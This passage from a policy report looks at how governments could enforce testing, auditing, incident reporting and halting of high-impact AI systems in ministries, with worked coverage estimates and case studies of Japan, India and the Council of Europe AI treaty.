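The board can demand a report on any project, including one that a ministry considers low-risk. A central body that had this power and could also overrule ministries could review a random sample of low-risk ratings each year. Reviewing a rating might take an outsider half a day, much less than a test, and officials would have a reason to be careful if they knew that someone might review their ratings.

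### Testing, and the queue for a test

The central body needs the power to refuse a system permission to operate. It also needs staff who can run the test, which many departments lack. Suppose a test takes two people three weeks. Testing 100 systems then takes 600 person-weeks, or a year's work for 15 people who each have 40 weeks available. Most governments could afford 15 testers. If they were spread across 20 departments, five departments would have nobody and the rest would have one person with no colleague to question the result. A shared team avoids this and can build experience with particular suppliers.

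Central testers may know a lot about statistics but nothing about radiology. The department's own specialists should therefore say which errors would be dangerous and help interpret the results, but they should not decide whether the system passes.

The strongest practical objection is delay. If the treasury pays for five testers instead of 15, the team completes about 33 tests a year and the last of the 100 systems waits three years. Patients lose out if a good scan-reading tool waits that long. Departments will also look for ways around the queue, for example by calling a finished system a pilot. In the Oakland study's terms, the centre has added another clearance point to a process that already had too many.

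A time limit on the centre's review helps, but there must be a rule for what happens when it runs out. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed centre ends up approving everything, while treating silence as refusal holds up departments because of a staff shortage they didn't cause. A reasonable compromise is to let a system go ahead under monitoring if its mistakes are easy to reverse, and to make it wait for a decision if it can stop someone's income or lead to an arrest. The centre could also approve outside testers and pay them itself, so that they don't depend on the department for their next contract. Japan has decided not to use outside certification for now.

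Systems already in use need a deadline too, or the commitment would cover only new ones. The United States gave agencies a year in its 2025 memorandum. In that time, 15 testers could just get through 100 systems, provided no new ones arrived.

### Checking the test

Whoever checks the tests needs access to the raw results and the right to rerun a test. An auditor is better suited to this job than the central body, which would be checking its own team's work. The Netherlands Court of Audit showed why access matters when it asked for privacy assessments and found that some did not exist.

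The auditor doesn't have to repeat every test. Suppose the testers have passed 50 systems and 10 of those passes are unsound. An auditor who retests 10 of the 50 at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one unsound pass, but will find only two on average. Retesting a sample is therefore a good way to detect a problem with the testing, but not to find every unsafe system. If the auditor finds an unsound pass, they should look at the other systems that the same testers passed.

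### Halting a system

Halting a system requires the authority to order it, a way to switch the system off, and staff who can take over its work. The 2025 American rule left it to agencies to halt their own systems, and the Dutch auditor could not order a halt.

The official who runs the fraud team should be able to stop the model at any time without asking permission. The central body should be able to order a halt after a failed test or a serious incident, and the department should be able to appeal to ministers while the model is off. If it could appeal first, even a weak case would delay the halt by months. The central body also has to consider the effects of a halt. Switching off a hospital's triage software on a Friday night could be worse than leaving it on until Monday, so the order might let it run until then if staff check every result.

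Switching off an AI system is easier when departments share a platform. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) describes GENAI, a government service that gives 180,000 employees access to generative AI and is meant to avoid depending too much on any one model. Whoever runs a service like this can withdraw a model from every ministry at once and offer another. If a supplier runs a system for a single department, the contract has to let the department suspend it without paying for the rest of the year. The department also has to practise working without the system. For example, the benefits department could read claims by hand for one day every year to check that it still can.

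### Reporting incidents

When a system causes harm, the central body needs the power to demand a report within days and to warn every other department that uses the system. CISA already uses its catalogue to warn departments about software flaws.

Japanese ministries report serious problems with generative AI, or signs of them, to the expert board, which advises on how to avoid a repeat. *各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (Japan's Digital Agency, 2026) lists 282 systems in use at the end of December 2025 and no such cases. There may have been none, since 212 of the 282 were general-purpose tools in which staff type a request or upload a file. But people may also be correcting wrong answers without reporting them. A central body could check by comparing the reports with complaints and successful appeals. It could also plant a known error in a few systems, under supervision, and see whether anyone reports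 it.

### Why 28 systems out of 100

The chances of getting through each step multiply, as with the clearances in Oakland. This example uses invented percentages and treats the steps as independent. Of 100 high-impact systems, departments list 80. Officials correctly classify 70% of those as high-impact, which leaves 56, and testers examine half of them. The commitment then covers 28 of the 100 systems.

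| Change | Listed | Rightly classified | Tested | Covered, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28 |
| More testing | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50 |
| Better lists and labels | 95% | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| All three | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81 |

*Illustrative coverage of the commitment.*

Testing is the weakest step, so improving it alone gains more than improving the other two together. But even if testers examined every system they knew about, the commitment would cover only 56 of the 100 high-impact systems. The centre might also overestimate its coverage without realising it. It would know of only 56 high-impact systems and 28 tests, so it could honestly report coverage of 50% when the true figure was 28%.

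The table's row for better lists and labels doesn't show the extra testing they would require. If the centre knows about 90 systems instead of 56, testing half of them takes 45 tests instead of 28. With the same number of testers, better lists don't add any coverage, but they let the testers choose the 28 most dangerous systems out of 90 instead of out of 56. A centre with little money should therefore do some of the finding and classifying first, which is fairly cheap, and then spend most of its budget on testers.

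Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests were sound or whether anyone could stop the systems. If 80% of the tests are sound and departments could halt 75% of the systems, the 28 fall to about 17. The real number may be lower, since a department that hides a system from the list probably hasn't prepared a way to switch it off.

### Choosing among the levers

| Lever | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
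|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Scope; authority to halt | Slow to change; supplies no testers |
| Budget approval | Finding and testing new systems | Misses systems already running and cheap tools |
| Purchasing terms | Access to a supplier's model; right to suspend it | No help with existing contracts or systems built in-house |
| Shared testing staff | Testing; a second opinion on labels | Cannot make a department submit a system |
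| Named officials | Halting; reporting incidents | Little use if the official doesn't control the system |
| Stop orders | Halting | Need evidence of a breach and staff to take over |
| Audit | Checking tests; finding gaps | Reaches few systems; usually cannot compel |
| Publication | Finding; challenging labels | Depends on readers; little use for secret systems |

*Levers for enforcing the commitment.*

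No government has tried all eight together, so any ranking of them is a judgement. Shared testers probably deserve the most money, because testing is the weakest step in the example and the other levers cannot replace the testers. Budget approval is the cheapest way to bring new systems to the testers. A stop order would rarely be necessary, but without that power, departments could ignore a failed test. Publication and named officials cost little and are worth having.

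The levers also depend on each other. A budget office can refuse to fund an untested system only if someone can test it within a reasonable time. Otherwise ministers will start granting exceptions, and departments will learn to ask for them.

### Japan's headquarters

Japan's AI Strategy Headquarters has about as much rank as a central body can have, but its legal powers are modest. Under the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), the prime minister chairs it and all the other ministers are members. It drafts the national AI plan, promotes the plan's implementation and coordinates policy. It may request documents, explanations and other cooperation from ministries and local governments. The Act doesn't let it test a system, withhold money or order a halt, and sets no penalty for a ministry that declines a request. A determined prime minister could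 still get a system switched off, but if the prime minister lost interest, the headquarters could only ask ministries to cooperate.

In December 2025 it issued guidelines on the appropriate use of AI, and the cabinet adopted the first national plan. Under the second plan, which followed in July 2026, the headquarters will set benchmarks, monitor progress and collect information on risk incidents, then encourage ministries to review their own AI rules voluntarily.

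The binding rule for ministries came from a different body, a council on digital policy, and the Digital Agency looks after it. Judged against the commitment, that arrangement is much stronger on paper than the headquarters:

- All 25 ministries and agencies report their generative AI systems, roughly every quarter. The list had 319 entries at the end of 2025, though 68 left the type of output blank.
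- The Digital Agency checks planned systems and how ministries are handling the risks, as part of its general oversight of government IT projects.
- Ministries must report likely high-risk projects to the expert board, which met six times between September 2025 and September 2026. The board gives advice, and the ministry decides.

The board has looked at some risks early. A working group discussed the risks of public-facing chatbots, and officials promised to pass its report to the National Tax Agency, according to the *Second Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026) from Japan's Digital Agency. But the Digital Agency withheld the page on high-risk projects from its published summary, so outsiders can't see which projects the ministries reported. They also can't tell why ministries stopped using 42 systems.

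Japan comes closest to having shared testing staff with its AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models and takes part in the board's work. In the second plan, Japan promises to give the institute more technical staff and connect its results to ministries' operations. If passing the institute's tests became a requirement, Japan would have most of what the testing step needs.

The headquarters also wants ministries to adopt AI quickly. The Act's purpose is to promote AI, and the plan's goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". Each ministry's chief AI officer must both encourage the use of AI and judge its risks. Combining these roles has some advantages, because departments cooperate more readily with an office that brings them useful tools, and the office has good reason to avoid a scandal. It becomes a problem when a failed test would delay a project that the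 prime minister has already announced. The simplest protection is to put the testers in a body that has no adoption targets and publishes the failures it finds.

### India's governance group

India's AI Governance and Economic Group is newer, announced by the electronics and IT ministry on 13 April 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* reports, citing the official statement, that it is the top body for coordinating AI policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators. Its chair, Vaishnaw, is the minister for electronics and IT, railways, and broadcasting. He can therefore give orders in those three areas but has to persuade the ministers in charge of the rest, whereas the prime minister chairs Japan's headquarters.

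The announcements describe policy development and coordination, which is a council's work. They don't mention powers to test systems, control budgets or order a halt, so those would have to come from purchasing rules or from the regulators that the group coordinates. Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) records that by late July the ministry had also set up an expert committee to advise the group.

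A group like this could still do some of the steps well. It could define which systems count as high-impact, so that each ministry did not have to write its own definition, and ask regulators to use the same one. In the example, better lists and labels raise coverage from 28 systems to 45, but only if somebody pays for 17 more tests. In India's federal system the states run the police, so the group's decisions would also not bind the forces that use much of the riskiest AI.

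### From a treaty to a department

An international commitment has to pass through more steps before it reaches departments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has drawn up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on the subject. It covers public bodies but not national defence. Among other things, it obliges governments to require tests of AI systems before first use, "where appropriate".

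The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it, according to the website of Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four ratifications still needed had to come from member states.

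Japan signed in February 2025, and its system shows how the duty could reach a project team. If parliament approved ratification, Japan would owe the duty to the other parties, but ministries would not yet have new instructions. The headquarters would then add the duty to its guidelines, which the AI Act already requires to follow the intent of international norms. The Digital Agency would write it into the binding rule, each ministry's chief AI officer would write it into the ministry's own rules, and a project team would then have to book the test.

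In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed principles for advanced AI under Japan's chairmanship, and by May 2025 Japan had a rule for its ministries that drew on them. But the emphasis can change when international principles become national policy. The headquarters' guidelines give the state four tasks, the first of which is to promote innovation by taking the lead in using AI.

A testing duty could easily disappear in the same way, because every level can decide that a test is not "appropriate" for its own systems. To prevent this, the national rule would have to name the categories of system that always need a test. Whether a department could ignore the rule would then depend on the same levers as for any domestic commitment. In the EU, the AI Act already puts binding duties on national departments, so a Dutch benefits office would probably see little change. India is not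 among the signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, so the treaty gives its ministries no duties.

Governments that join will also have to report to each other on how they apply the treaty. A government could truthfully report that it has a law, a guideline and an officer in every ministry even if nobody had tested the fraud model. It would be harder to meet this requirement with paperwork alone if each report had to state how many high-impact systems the government has found, how many of those it has tested, how many failed and how many it has halted.
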